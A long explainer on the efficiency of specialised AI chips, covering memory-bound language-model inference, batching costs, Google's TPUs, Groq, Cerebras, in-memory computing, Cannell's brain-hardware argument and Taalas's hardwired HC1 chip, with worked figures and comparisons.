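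Most of the work in H.264 is motion estimation. The encoder takes a block of 16 × 16 pixels and looks for the most similar block in an earlier frame, so it only has to store the differences. To compare two blocks, it subtracts them pixel by pixel and adds up the sizes of the differences. This operation closely resembles a multiply-accumulate.

| Version of the chip | Energy compared with the ASIC |
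|---|---|
| Four ordinary processors | 500 times |
| With wide parallel instructions | 50 times |
| With custom circuits as well | 3 times |

The ordinary processors used about 140 pJ per instruction, although the operations needed only a few tenths of a picojoule. Hameed and colleagues calculated that eliminating the fetching and decoding of instructions would improve efficiency by less than a third. Removing everything except the arithmetic units would have cut energy use by a factor of 20, to about 25 times what the operations needed. The arithmetic units were presumably far larger than such simple operations require.

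The first round of changes added instructions that work on 8 to 18 values at once and let the processor start two or three instructions per cycle. It also fused common sequences into single instructions, some of which replaced multiplications with shifts and additions. The fusing cut energy use by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes cut it by a factor of ten, but about 90% of the energy still went into overhead.

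Making the instructions even wider would not have closed the gap. Each instruction has to carry out hundreds of operations to spread 140 pJ thinly enough, and ordinary registers can't supply that many numbers at once. Many of the blocks were also too small to fill a wider unit.

The second round therefore added custom storage along with custom arithmetic. For motion estimation, Hameed and colleagues built an array that compares 256 pixels in one cycle. Its registers deliver all 16 rows of a block at once and can shift the whole image by one pixel in any of four directions. After a shift, the registers still hold 240 of the 256 pixels, so the array needs only 16 new ones. For this stage, the custom circuits were 20 to 30 times better than the wide instructions alone.

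The last stage of the encoder packs the results into as few bits as possible. It processes them one at a time, with many branches, so wide instructions barely helped. This stage used less than 2% of the energy at the start, but it used the most once the other stages had improved. Custom circuits cut its energy use by a factor of 8, compared with factors of 60 to 350 for the other stages.

The finished chip was still a programmable processor, although it needed two or three special units for each part of the algorithm. Programmability therefore adds little overhead as long as each instruction does enough work. Tensor cores rely on the same principle.

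Hameed and colleagues gave two reasons why other programs would gain less. Floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video, so the overhead matters less. And if a program uses most of its energy on memory, an ASIC will use about as much energy as a processor. The second reason applies to language models.

### Why a language model waits for its memory

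To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every weight of an ordinary language model. For 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, this is 16 billion bytes. On a chip that moves 4.8 terabytes (4.8 trillion bytes) per second, the reading takes

16 billion ÷ 4.8 trillion = 1/300 of a second

The chip can't generate more than 300 tokens per second, however fast its multipliers are. Storing each weight in one byte would raise the limit to 600.

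Most of the multipliers are idle in the meantime. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes per second, according to Dally. For a single user, each one-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs about 6 trillion operations per second. Its arithmetic circuits can perform about 2,000 trillion, so a single user occupies about 0.3% of their capacity. That capacity doubles if half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them.

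Actual speeds are lower than the memory limit. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for a start-up that is designing a rival chip, measured a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights on Nvidia's B300. This GPU moves 8 trillion bytes per second, which limits the model to 500 tokens per second, but the model generated only about 260. A model with a sixteenth as many weights was only three times as fast. The timings suggest that each token's time includes about 1.1 milliseconds that doesn't depend on the size of the model. They attribute most of this fixed time to software and the scheduling of instructions, though they inferred this from the timings without examining the software directly.

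A specialised chip can therefore save time by building the sequence of operations into the circuit, which avoids the fixed overhead, and by keeping the weights in memory on the chip, where reading them is much faster.

### Sharing the weights among many users

A GPU can also batch requests, so that each read of the model's weights serves many users. With 100 users, the chip with a limit of 300 tokens per second could write up to 30,000 per second in total, provided its multipliers can keep up, but no single user would get more than 300.

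Serving many users at once greatly lowers the price per token. Suppose the chip costs $3 an hour to run and, at full speed for one user, generates 1.08 million tokens an hour. Those tokens cost $2.78 per million. If the chip serves 100 users at once, each at the same speed, the price falls to 2.8 cents per million.

Suppose a specialised chip costs the same as the GPU but writes 3,000 tokens per second for one user, because its weights are next to its multipliers. It has no slow reading of weights from memory to share among users, so assume that its total output stays the same when several people use it. Its tokens then cost 28 cents per million. The chip is ten times as fast as the GPU for a single user, but its tokens cost ten times as much as the GPU's do with 100 users. Someone who compared only single-user speeds would wrongly conclude that the chip's tokens cost a tenth as much.

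Batching saves less in practice than in this example, because each user's conversation also takes up memory. Users can share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which stores the numbers that the attention step needs for every earlier token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the effect on a B300 running a model with 1.7 billion weights, in conversations of about 16,000 tokens.

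| Users | Time per token for each user | Tokens per second in total | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 milliseconds | 445 | 994 millijoules |
| 4 | 2.95 milliseconds | 1,284 | 459 millijoules |
| 16 | 6.35 milliseconds | 2,346 | 347 millijoules |

With sixteen users, the chip produced about five times as many tokens per second as with one, using about a third of the energy per token. The gains flatten because the weights take up only about 2 gigabytes while each conversation takes up 1.9. Of the 32 gigabytes that the chip reads at each step for sixteen users, 30 are for the conversations. Each additional user adds about 0.28 milliseconds to the step, so even a very large batch could not exceed about 3,600 tokens per second.

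A specialised chip can save more when conversations are shorter. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so at 1,000 tokens it would take up only about 0.11 gigabytes per user. Sixteen such users would need less than 4 gigabytes per step, about as much as one user with a long conversation. The saving therefore depends on the length of the conversations as well as the number of users sharing the GPU.

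Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that batching saves the operator energy only by making the user wait longer. Their measure, energy per token multiplied by waiting time, is almost the same for sixteen users as for one. This measure is reasonable for a model that has to check a message before anyone can read it. It is less suitable for estimating what AI labour would cost, since many buyers would accept a slower worker at a much lower price. Speed is still worth paying for in long chains of reasoning, where each token can be generated only after the one before it.

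### A gain that comes only once

When an ASIC replaces a processor, it removes the overhead of instructions and unnecessary data movement. The next ASIC for the same algorithm can't remove that overhead again. It can use better transistors, but processors benefit from those too.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff used data on about 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to estimate how much faster a chip should be from having more and better transistors alone. Dividing a chip's actual improvement by this estimate gives the improvement from better design.

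Bitcoin mining is the clearest case, because miners compute the same fixed function repeatedly. The best mining ASICs did almost 600 times as much work per square millimetre as the earliest ones. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 300 and better design for about 2. The best ASICs did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as a CPU, so the earliest must already have done about 1,000 times as much. Most of the benefit of specialisation therefore came from the initial move from CPUs to ASICs.

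Other mature applications followed the same pattern. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast over roughly a decade, but the fastest made slightly worse use of their transistors than the oldest. Graphics performance on GPUs improved by a factor of 13 to 16, with design contributing a factor of 1.6 at most and possibly nothing. This method somewhat understates designers' contribution, since using more transistors also takes skill, but it shows how little they could gain without better transistors.

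Neural networks were an exception. Between about 2015 and 2018, reprogrammable chips running image-recognition networks became up to six times as efficient in their use of transistors. The field was young, and researchers were still finding ways to do the same job with fewer multiplications. A new algorithm or number format brings a new gain, but each gain is limited too. For instance, designers who start from 8 bits per weight can halve the precision only three times before they reach a single bit.

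The energy needed for arithmetic sets the final limit on these savings. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated an 8-bit multiply-accumulate circuit at 5 nm and found that each operation needs 0.246 pJ. Their small model performs about 3.6 billion of these operations per token in a long conversation, so its arithmetic uses 0.89 millijoules per token. No chip could run the same model with the same arithmetic circuit using less energy, so a chip that used twice this minimum could be improved by at most a factor of two.

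A one-time gain from specialised hardware brings forward the forecast date of human-level AI without changing the rate of progress afterwards. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would bring the date forward by about 20 years, and a tenfold gain by less than 7.

### Compared with what?

A claim that a chip is 100 times better means little unless it specifies the hardware being replaced. One video ASIC was 500 times as efficient as ordinary processors but only 50 times as efficient as processors with wide instructions. Eliminating instruction overhead could improve efficiency by a factor of about 21 over a processor that performs one multiply-accumulate per instruction, but only about 1.2 over a GPU's tensor cores.

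The age of the hardware used for comparison matters just as much. NVIDIA reports that the peak speed of its GPUs for running neural networks grew about 1,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of only about 2.5, while number formats contributed about 16, matrix and similar instructions about 12.5, and skipping zeros about 2. A chip 1,000 times as fast as the 2012 GPU would therefore only match the 2023 one. These are peak speeds, and a language model limited by memory speed gains much less.

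The baseline also depends on how the GPU is used. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's measurements, the B300 used 1,120 times the minimum energy with one user and 391 times with sixteen. They ran standard software without special tuning, and estimate that careful tuning would roughly halve their own chip's projected advantage.

Cannell's estimate of a 10,000-fold saving was relative to CPUs, which have slower memory and no matrix units. Today's GPUs already provide part of that saving, so applying the full factor to the cost of running AI on GPUs counts that part twice.

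## Chips that can load any neural network

An accelerator lacks most of a GPU's flexibility, but its owner can still load a new network at any time. Google has run accelerators of its own design since 2015 and has published a detailed comparison of them with competing CPUs and GPUs.

### Google's first TPU

From 2006 on, Google's engineers considered special chips several times and decided against them, because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare machines for almost nothing. They changed their minds in 2013, when a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force Google to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip that followed, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The engineers aimed for ten times the performance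 per dollar of a GPU, and they designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. It could only run trained networks, and Google bought ordinary GPUs to train them.

The TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, the grid of 256 × 256 multipliers from the previous section. A 2 × 2 grid is enough to show the timing. Each row handles one input and each column one neuron. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4, the first neuron has weights of 2 and 5, and the second has weights of 1 and 3. In the first clock cycle, the 3 enters the top row and is multiplied by the first neuron's weight of 2, which gives 6. In the second cycle, this total moves down one cell as the 4 enters the bottom row, and the first neuron's final total is 6 + 4 × 5 = 26. In the same cycle, the 3 moves one cell to the right and starts the second neuron's total at 3 × 1 = 3. In the third cycle, that total moves down as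 the 4 moves right, and the second neuron's final total is 3 + 4 × 3 = 15.

The top left cell is free again in the second cycle, so the next set of inputs can enter right behind the first. In the real grid, a new set of 256 inputs enters every cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, the 65,536 cells perform 46 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 92 trillion operations if the multiplication and addition are counted separately.

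A single 12-byte instruction starts a matrix multiplication for a whole batch of requests. For a batch of 200, this takes 13 million multiply-accumulates, so the overhead of fetching and decoding the instruction hardly matters. The control circuits occupy 2% of the chip.

To load a network, a programmer describes it in Google's TensorFlow software, typically in 100 to 1,500 lines. The first time the network runs, a driver translates the description into TPU instructions and copies the weights into 8 gigabytes of memory next to the chip, which can hold many networks at once. The chip has about a dozen instructions, and the five important ones read inputs, read weights, multiply, apply the non-linear function and write results. An ordinary CPU in the same server runs the rest of the application.

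### The comparison of 2017

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that made up 95% of the work on Google's TPUs. They compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 graphics card, both of which Google was using in 2015.

| Type of network (two of each) | Share of TPU work | TPU speed against the CPU | TPU speed against the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61% | 41 and 18.5 times | 17 and 60 times |
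| Recurrent | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 times | 8 and 1 times |
| Convolutional | 5% | 40 and 71 times | 25 and 26 times |

On average, weighting each network by how much Google used it, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The speedup varied widely among the six networks and was smallest for the two recurrent ones. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and one of the two was part of Google's translation system, so they are the closest of the six to a language model.

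The reason was that the TPU could read only 34 billion bytes per second from memory. At one byte per weight, it had to use each weight about 1,350 times to keep its multipliers busy. The larger of the fully connected networks ran in batches of 200, so it used each weight 200 times. That is 15% of 1,350, and the network reached 13% of the chip's peak speed. The recurrent networks used each weight 64 or 96 times and reached 3% to 4%. Convolutional networks apply the same weights all over an image, and one of them used each weight 2,888 times and reached 93%.

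A time limit accounted for part of the TPU's lead over the GPU. The developers of the larger fully connected network wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet this limit, the GPU had to work in batches of 16, and it produced 13,461 answers per second, 37% of what it could do with larger batches. The TPU met the limit with batches of 200 and produced 225,000 answers per second, almost 17 times as many. Without the limit, the GPU reached 36,465 answers per second and the TPU 280,000, less than 8 times as many.

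The GPU in the comparison, the K80, was also weak by later standards. It had no matrix units, and it ran the networks in floating-point arithmetic while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia has since added both matrix units and short number formats to its GPUs, so the factor of 15 can't be used to estimate a TPU's advantage over a GPU today.

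Google doesn't publish what it pays for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used electricity as a stand-in for cost. Counting the whole server, including the host CPU that feeds the accelerators, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU. Without the host CPU, the figures rise to 25 to 29 times the GPU and 41 to 83 times the CPU. The higher figures describe the chip better, but the lower ones are more relevant to cost because a buyer has to pay for the whole server.

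They also simulated changes to the design. A faster clock barely changed the average speed. A 512 × 512 grid made the chip slightly slower, because real matrices leave more of it unused. A 600 × 600 matrix takes nine passes of 2 microseconds each through the smaller grid, or 18 microseconds, but four passes of 8 microseconds each through the larger one, or 32 microseconds. The most helpful change was giving the TPU the same kind of memory as the K80, which would have roughly tripled its average speed.

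### Separate chips for training and inference

Google's latest designs follow that lesson. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two chips that Google announced in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference.

Training mainly needs arithmetic, because each weight is applied to a whole batch of text at once. The 8t can perform up to 12.6 quadrillion (thousand trillion) operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and reads 6.5 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. The 8i is slower at arithmetic, at up to 10.1 quadrillion operations per second, but reads memory faster, at 8.6 trillion bytes per second. With 4-bit weights, the 8t has to use each weight it reads about 480 times to keep its multipliers busy, and the 8i about 290 times. The first TPU, which was built only for inference, had to use each weight 1,350 times.

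The 8i also has 384 megabytes of fast memory on the chip, three times as much as the 8t. Google wants this memory to hold each conversation's key-value cache. In the small model from the previous section, the cache for a 16,000-token conversation took up 1.9 gigabytes, so one chip could hold the cache for about 3,200 tokens. But a model usually runs on many chips, and 1,024 of them have about 390 gigabytes of this memory in total.

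The wiring between chips differs too. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Those sub-networks sit on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other. The 8t connects its chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels half the length of each dimension, 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. The 8i's layout needs at most seven steps for the same number of chips. Fewer steps matter more for inference than for training, because a user is waiting for the result.

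The two chips differ only in emphasis, and either can do both jobs. Google had already sold two variants of its fifth generation, v5p and v5e, before returning to a single design for the next two generations, according to Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026). ServeTheHome reports that Google's engineers explained why they split the design again at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. They said that they see a wider range of uses than before, and that mixtures of experts create so much traffic between chips that adding arithmetic capacity is no longer enough.

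In November Google announced two more eighth-generation TPUs. TPU 8i Max doubles the 8i's arithmetic and memory speed, and TPU 8tx is for customers with confidential data. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so the newest TPU generally available for cloud customers to rent is still the seventh-generation Ironwood. Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), and some of them install the chips in their own data centres.

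Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for training and up to 1.8 times for inference, with up to twice its performance per watt for both. Ironwood was a single design for both jobs, so these figures set a rough upper limit on the gain from using separate designs for training and inference. The actual gain is presumably lower, because the figures also include other improvements between the generations. They compare only TPUs, so they don't help a buyer choose between a TPU and a GPU.

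### Keeping the weights on the chip

Nvidia sells an inference accelerator to go with its GPUs, but its current line has no separate training chip. CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a maker of inference chips, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. Ross had earlier worked on the first TPU and co-wrote the 2017 paper.

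The Groq chip, which Nvidia calls an LPU, stores weights in static memory (SRAM) next to its arithmetic circuits. SRAM is much faster than the memory chips that surround a GPU, but each bit takes up far more silicon. Because the Groq chip's memory is faster and smaller, it can read all of it many more times per second than a GPU can. If a model fills the memory and serves one user, the number of full reads per second is also the most tokens the chip can generate per second. The table's figures for the Rubin GPU come from 3DTested, a hardware news site, and the rest come from Jouppi and colleagues, Gupta and Mugazambi, and NVIDIA.

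| Chip | Memory for weights | Bytes read per second | Complete reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (2015) | 8 gigabytes | 34 billion | 4 |
| TPU 8t | 216 gigabytes | 6.5 trillion | 30 |
| TPU 8i | 288 gigabytes | 8.6 trillion | 30 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 gigabytes | 22 trillion | 76 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 gigabytes | 150 trillion | 300,000 |

The LPU reads about seven times as many bytes per second as the Rubin GPU, but holds less than a five-hundredth as much. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each takes up 500 gigabytes. Two Rubin GPUs can store it, but holding it in SRAM takes 1,000 LPUs, or four of the racks that Nvidia sells with 256 LPUs each. An operator therefore needs many customers for the same model before such a system makes sense.

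For the same reason, Nvidia doesn't offer the LPU as a replacement for the GPU. The key-value caches of long conversations would quickly fill the SRAM. In *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, user nl quotes Nvidia's account of how the two chips divide the work. The GPUs read the prompt and do the attention step, which needs the cache. The LPUs run the layers in between, which need only weights, so each new token passes back and forth between the two chips at every layer of the model.

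In August 2026 NVIDIA reported that this system generated 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, in conversations of 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA said this was four times as fast as the nearest competing platform. A single Rubin GPU running this model at one byte per weight could generate at most about 700 tokens per second, even if reading the cache took no time.

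It is harder to tell whether the tokens are also cheaper. NVIDIA projects that its new GPUs and LPUs together will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt for models with a trillion weights. 3DTested explains that this comparison is with Blackwell GPUs, the previous generation, on their own, and applies at a price of $45 per million tokens. Some of the gain therefore comes from the newer GPUs. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产，Vera Rubin推理效率数倍提升，SpaceXAI加码智能体与太空AI*, NVIDIA has also said that Rubin GPUs deliver up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. The two claims involve different models and workloads, so dividing 35 by 30 would not isolate the LPUs' share of the gain. But the gain could be much smaller than 35 times in a comparison with Rubin GPUs alone.

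NVIDIA's projection covers several price levels, from free use to $150 per million tokens, and most of its case for the LPU is based on the expensive ones, where customers pay for speed. Its other headline figure, ten times the revenue per watt, depends on those prices. An operator can earn more from the same electricity because fast tokens sell for more, but this would not make AI labour cheaper.

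Cerebras, a rival of Nvidia, compensates for the small capacity of SRAM by making an enormous chip. Its WSE-3 has 57 times the area of Nvidia's H100 GPU, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. Its service opened in August 2024, offering 1,800 tokens per second on a model with 8 billion weights and 450 on one with 70 billion. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) confirms the speed for the smaller model with a test that ran at 1,833 tokens per second. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model fits on one chip and the larger one needs four.

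For a single user, an H100 could generate at most about 190 tokens per second with the smaller model, so the Cerebras chip was almost ten times as fast. But it used 57 times as much silicon, so a single stream of 1,800 tokens per second works out to about 32 per second for each H100's worth of silicon. The chip is therefore economical only if it serves many users at the same time. 3DTested reports that OpenAI has signed up for Cerebras capacity to run some of its most advanced models, so some buyers apparently find the price acceptable.

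### Computing inside the memory

Even in an LPU, each weight travels a short distance from its memory cell to a multiplier. In-memory computing removes this step by doing the multiplication in the memory cell. Rager and Webster describe it as a key feature of neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain. In the brain, a connection between two nerve cells both stores a strength and applies it.

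The usual design is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. One such resistor is the memristor, whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, which is 1 divided by the resistance. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance a weight, the current represents their product. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the total current in the wire represents the weighted sum of the inputs.

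The neuron from the first section had inputs of 0.5, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6. Let an input of 1 correspond to 0.1 volts and a weight of 1 to a conductance of 10 microsiemens, so that a product of 1 gives a current of 1 microampere. A conductance can't be negative, so the designer uses two output wires, one for positive weights and one for negative ones. The currents are then

- positive wire: 0.05 V × 8 µS + 0.1 V × 6 µS = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 µA
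- negative wire: 0.2 V × 3 µS = 0.6 µA

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.4, and adding the bias of 0.1 gives 0.5, as before. A larger grid takes no longer. In principle, a grid with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 pairs of output wires would do all 16.8 million of the layer's multiply-accumulates in one step, without moving any weights.

In practice, three problems reduce this saving. The first is noise. No one can set a conductance exactly, and a cell can read slightly differently each time. Suppose every cell in a column of 256 is off by a random 5%, and each contributes a current of about the same size. The errors partly cancel, so together they come to about 5% of √256, or 0.8 times one cell's current. Because a neural network has both positive and negative weights, the currents partly cancel too, and their total is typically only about 16 times one cell's current. The error is therefore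 about 5% of the total, compared with a harmless 0.3% if all the currents had the same sign. Designers can use several cells per weight, which takes more chip area, or train the network to tolerate noise, which takes extra training and may reduce accuracy.

The second problem is that stored weights drift. Some designs store them in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 64-core chip of this kind from 2022. After a cell is written, its conductance falls slowly, roughly as a power of the time elapsed. With an exponent of −0.05, it loses about 11% for every tenfold increase in that time. Cells drift at different rates, which changes the weights relative to one another, so the chip can't fully correct the error by scaling up its outputs, and the owner has to rewrite the weights from time to time.

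The third problem is conversion. The other parts of the chip are digital, so circuits at the edge of the grid must turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. Suppose one conversion to 8 bits takes 2 pJ. Spread over a column of 256 cells, this is 0.008 pJ per multiply-accumulate, about a thirtieth of the 0.246 pJ that Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated for a digital circuit. But many designs avoid precise input voltages by feeding in an 8-bit input one bit at a time, which takes eight conversions. This raises the energy to 0.06 pJ per multiply-accumulate, about a quarter of the digital figure. The energy rises further if negative weights need a second column with its own converter. Each additional bit of precision also at least doubles the energy a converter uses.

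Keeping the weights in place saves more energy. For one user, fetching an 8-bit weight from off-chip memory takes about 40 pJ, far more than any of these conversions. However, SRAM designs also avoid most of that energy use, as does batching on a GPU.

Adjustable resistors wear out and are slow to write, so a language model's key-value cache usually has to stay in ordinary memory. In the previous section's measurements with sixteen users, weights were only 2 of the 32 gigabytes read at each step, so storing them in a resistor grid would have removed a sixteenth of the traffic. For a single user with the same long conversation, it would have removed about half.

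### Cannell's argument about memory

Jacob Cannell, who estimated the inefficiency of CPUs at a factor of 10,000, made a stronger claim about GPUs in about 2011. The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse stores a strength and applies it in place, so the brain can use nearly its whole memory at every step. But the brain takes only perhaps a thousand steps per second. An electronic circuit with the same layout could take about a billion, so it would think a million times as fast as a person and go through a subjective year in about 30 seconds.

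A GPU of that time held about a billion bytes in memory and could read about 100 of them per clock cycle, so reading the whole memory once took ten million cycles. Storing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take 100,000 such GPUs. At a billion cycles per second, they could go through all the synapses 100 times a second, roughly the speed of a living brain. Cannell concluded that GPUs with the same area and power as the cortex-like circuit would be about a million times slower.

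On this account, the cause is geometry. A flat chip keeps its memory in one area and its arithmetic in another, and all data has to cross the boundary between them. Doubling the sides of a square memory quadruples its capacity but only doubles the length of that boundary, so larger memories take longer to read. GPUs haven't improved in this respect in more than a decade. The 2011 model could read all of its memory about 100 times per second, and a Rubin GPU can do so 76 times per second.

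Several parts of the argument were weaker. Cannell assumed a complete understanding of the brain's circuits, which nobody had. The parts of the brain also exchange about 100 billion bits per second, and a brain running a million times faster would have to exchange 100 quadrillion. Cannell hoped that optical links would eventually carry this much data, but accepted in the discussion that the links available then would limit the speedup to a factor of 100 to 1,000. Cannell also estimated that the memory for one artificial brain would cost about $200,000, assuming that memristors, which Hewlett-Packard expected to sell in 2013, would soon be as cheap as flash memory. When readers questioned this, Cannell said that memristors were not essential and would be perhaps a tenfold improvement over ordinary transistors.

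Chips that imitated the brain with ordinary transistors did not beat GPUs either. In the mid-2010s Cannell compared several at equal area. In the area of a GPU, HICANN, a research chip, could hold about 1 million synapses and update each a million times per second. A GPU could match that total of about a trillion updates per second, but its memory held a billion synapses or more. The networks that researchers were then training had 1 to 10 billion, so HICANN would have needed at least 1,000 times as much silicon. HICANN was at a disadvantage because it used old technology, and modern transistors would have made it about 40 times as dense. IBM's TrueNorth, which used modern transistors, held 256 million low-precision synapses and ran more slowly. A language model with 8 billion weights would need 32 TrueNorth chips just to store them.

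Cannell thought the main advantage of such chips was that they save energy by not moving data. The drawback was cost, because a chip that stores every synapse next to its arithmetic has to use logic silicon for all of them, and logic silicon was about ten times as expensive per transistor as memory silicon. Such a chip also can't easily use one stored weight in several places or store compressed weights. The LPU and the Cerebras chip involve the same tradeoff between speed and storage.

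About twelve years after the original argument, when GPT-4 was already in use, a reader asked Cannell how accurate it had been. Cannell replied that memristors had been "overhyped and crashed", though research on them continued. The prediction that computing would become massively parallel had come true through Nvidia's GPUs. These GPUs still couldn't run large brain-like networks at high speed, for the reason Cannell had given, but researchers had found a type of network that avoids the problem.

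That network was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A brain-like recurrent network has to finish one word before it can start the next, because its result becomes part of the next input. It therefore has to read each weight from memory again for every word. A transformer in training processes all the words of a text together. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, the GPU uses each weight 4,096 times per fetch, so memory speed hardly matters. Cannell estimated that GPUs can run transformers perhaps 10,000 times as fast as brain-like networks, though the computation is somewhat less general.

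The million-fold penalty was therefore real for one way of computing, and researchers avoided part of it by changing the algorithm to suit their hardware. As Cannell noted, a GPU that writes text for a single user still has to read every weight for every token. SRAM chips address this remaining problem. An LPU can read its memory 4,000 times as often as a Rubin GPU can, but each token still has to pass through dozens of layers and many chips in turn, and the measured lead over the nearest competitor was a factor of four.

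## Chips with one trained model built in

A hardwired-model chip has the weights of one trained model built into its circuit, so it never has to fetch them from outside. Unlike an accelerator, it cannot load new networks. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to the 1980s. The idea was less attractive when each task needed its own network. A large language model can do many jobs, so a chip that runs only one may be useful to many customers.

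### How a weight becomes part of a circuit

The simplest way to build a trained model into a chip is to store its weights in read-only memory. Each bit is a place where two wires either connect or don't, and the manufacturer sets the pattern once. This takes about one transistor per bit, whereas SRAM, which the owner can rewrite, normally takes six. The chip still has to read the weights, but they can be right next to the multipliers.

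A second method gives every weight its own constant multiplier, made of the shifts and additions described earlier. If the weight is 5, or 101 in binary, the circuit shifts the input two places to the left and adds the original input, since 5x = 4x + x. For an input of 6, or 110, the shift gives 11000 (24), and adding 110 (6) gives 11110 (30). Subtraction can save steps. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) gives the example of 7, which takes two additions as 4x + 2x + x but only one subtraction as 8x − x. A weight of zero needs no circuit.

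The third method stores the weights in the pattern of the chip's metal wires. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, start from the fact that a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. A neuron in their example model has 2,880 inputs, so many inputs share the same weight, and the circuit can add those inputs together before multiplying. Suppose inputs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 have weights of 5, 2, 5 and 2. The usual order takes four multiplications:

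5 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 41

Grouping the inputs by weight takes two:

5 × (3 + 4) + 2 × (1 + 2) = 41

An input's weight depends entirely on which group its wire leads to, so all the neurons can have identical transistors and differ only in their wiring. With this grouping, a full neuron needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so the circuit can add them up just by counting ones.

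Liu and colleagues compared the methods by laying out the circuits in design software. Their wired version took up a fifteenth of the area of separate constant multipliers, and slightly less area than the SRAM an ordinary chip would need just to store the same weights.

### Taalas's HC1

In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled the HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, built in. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip has an area of 815 square millimetres and about 53 billion transistors, and is made in TSMC's 6 nm technology. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting every transistor on the chip, whereas storing a 3-bit weight in SRAM would take 18 transistors.

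Taalas uses a form of read-only memory. The company, as quoted on Hacker News, describes a "mask ROM recall fabric" that stores four bits and does the related multiplication in the same place. A commenter there estimated that a chip of this size could hold at most about 3 gigabytes of SRAM. Eight billion 3-bit weights take up 3 gigabytes, so by that estimate SRAM would have left no room for arithmetic.

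The chip is very fast for a single user:

| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 GPU | 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |

heise online's own trial of the public chatbot reached almost 16,000 tokens per second, so the speed is real. The savings in cost and power are company claims. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, writes as the head of Taalas that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by an author who has worked for Taalas as a contractor, puts the power of one card at around 250 watts. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so the tenfold figure presumably compares whole systems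 and not single cards.

The model on the chip is also worse than the original. Most versions of Llama 3.1 8B use 16 bits per weight. Taalas used a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and a 3-bit weight can take only eight different values. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations", and The Kaitchup reports a clear effect on quality, but neither gives test scores. The loss is partly due to timing, because there was no standard format for such short numbers when Taalas began the design. Its second generation, the HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format.

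The owner of an HC1 can still adjust the maximum length of a conversation and add low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that modify the effect of the built-in ones. The chip has some SRAM to hold the adapters and the key-value cache. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter might first reduce the inputs to 16 numbers and then expand these to 4,096 corrections, which the chip adds to the layer's normal output. This takes 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 extra weights, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million. An adapter can suit the model to a particular task, but the built-in model is still a small one from mid-2024.

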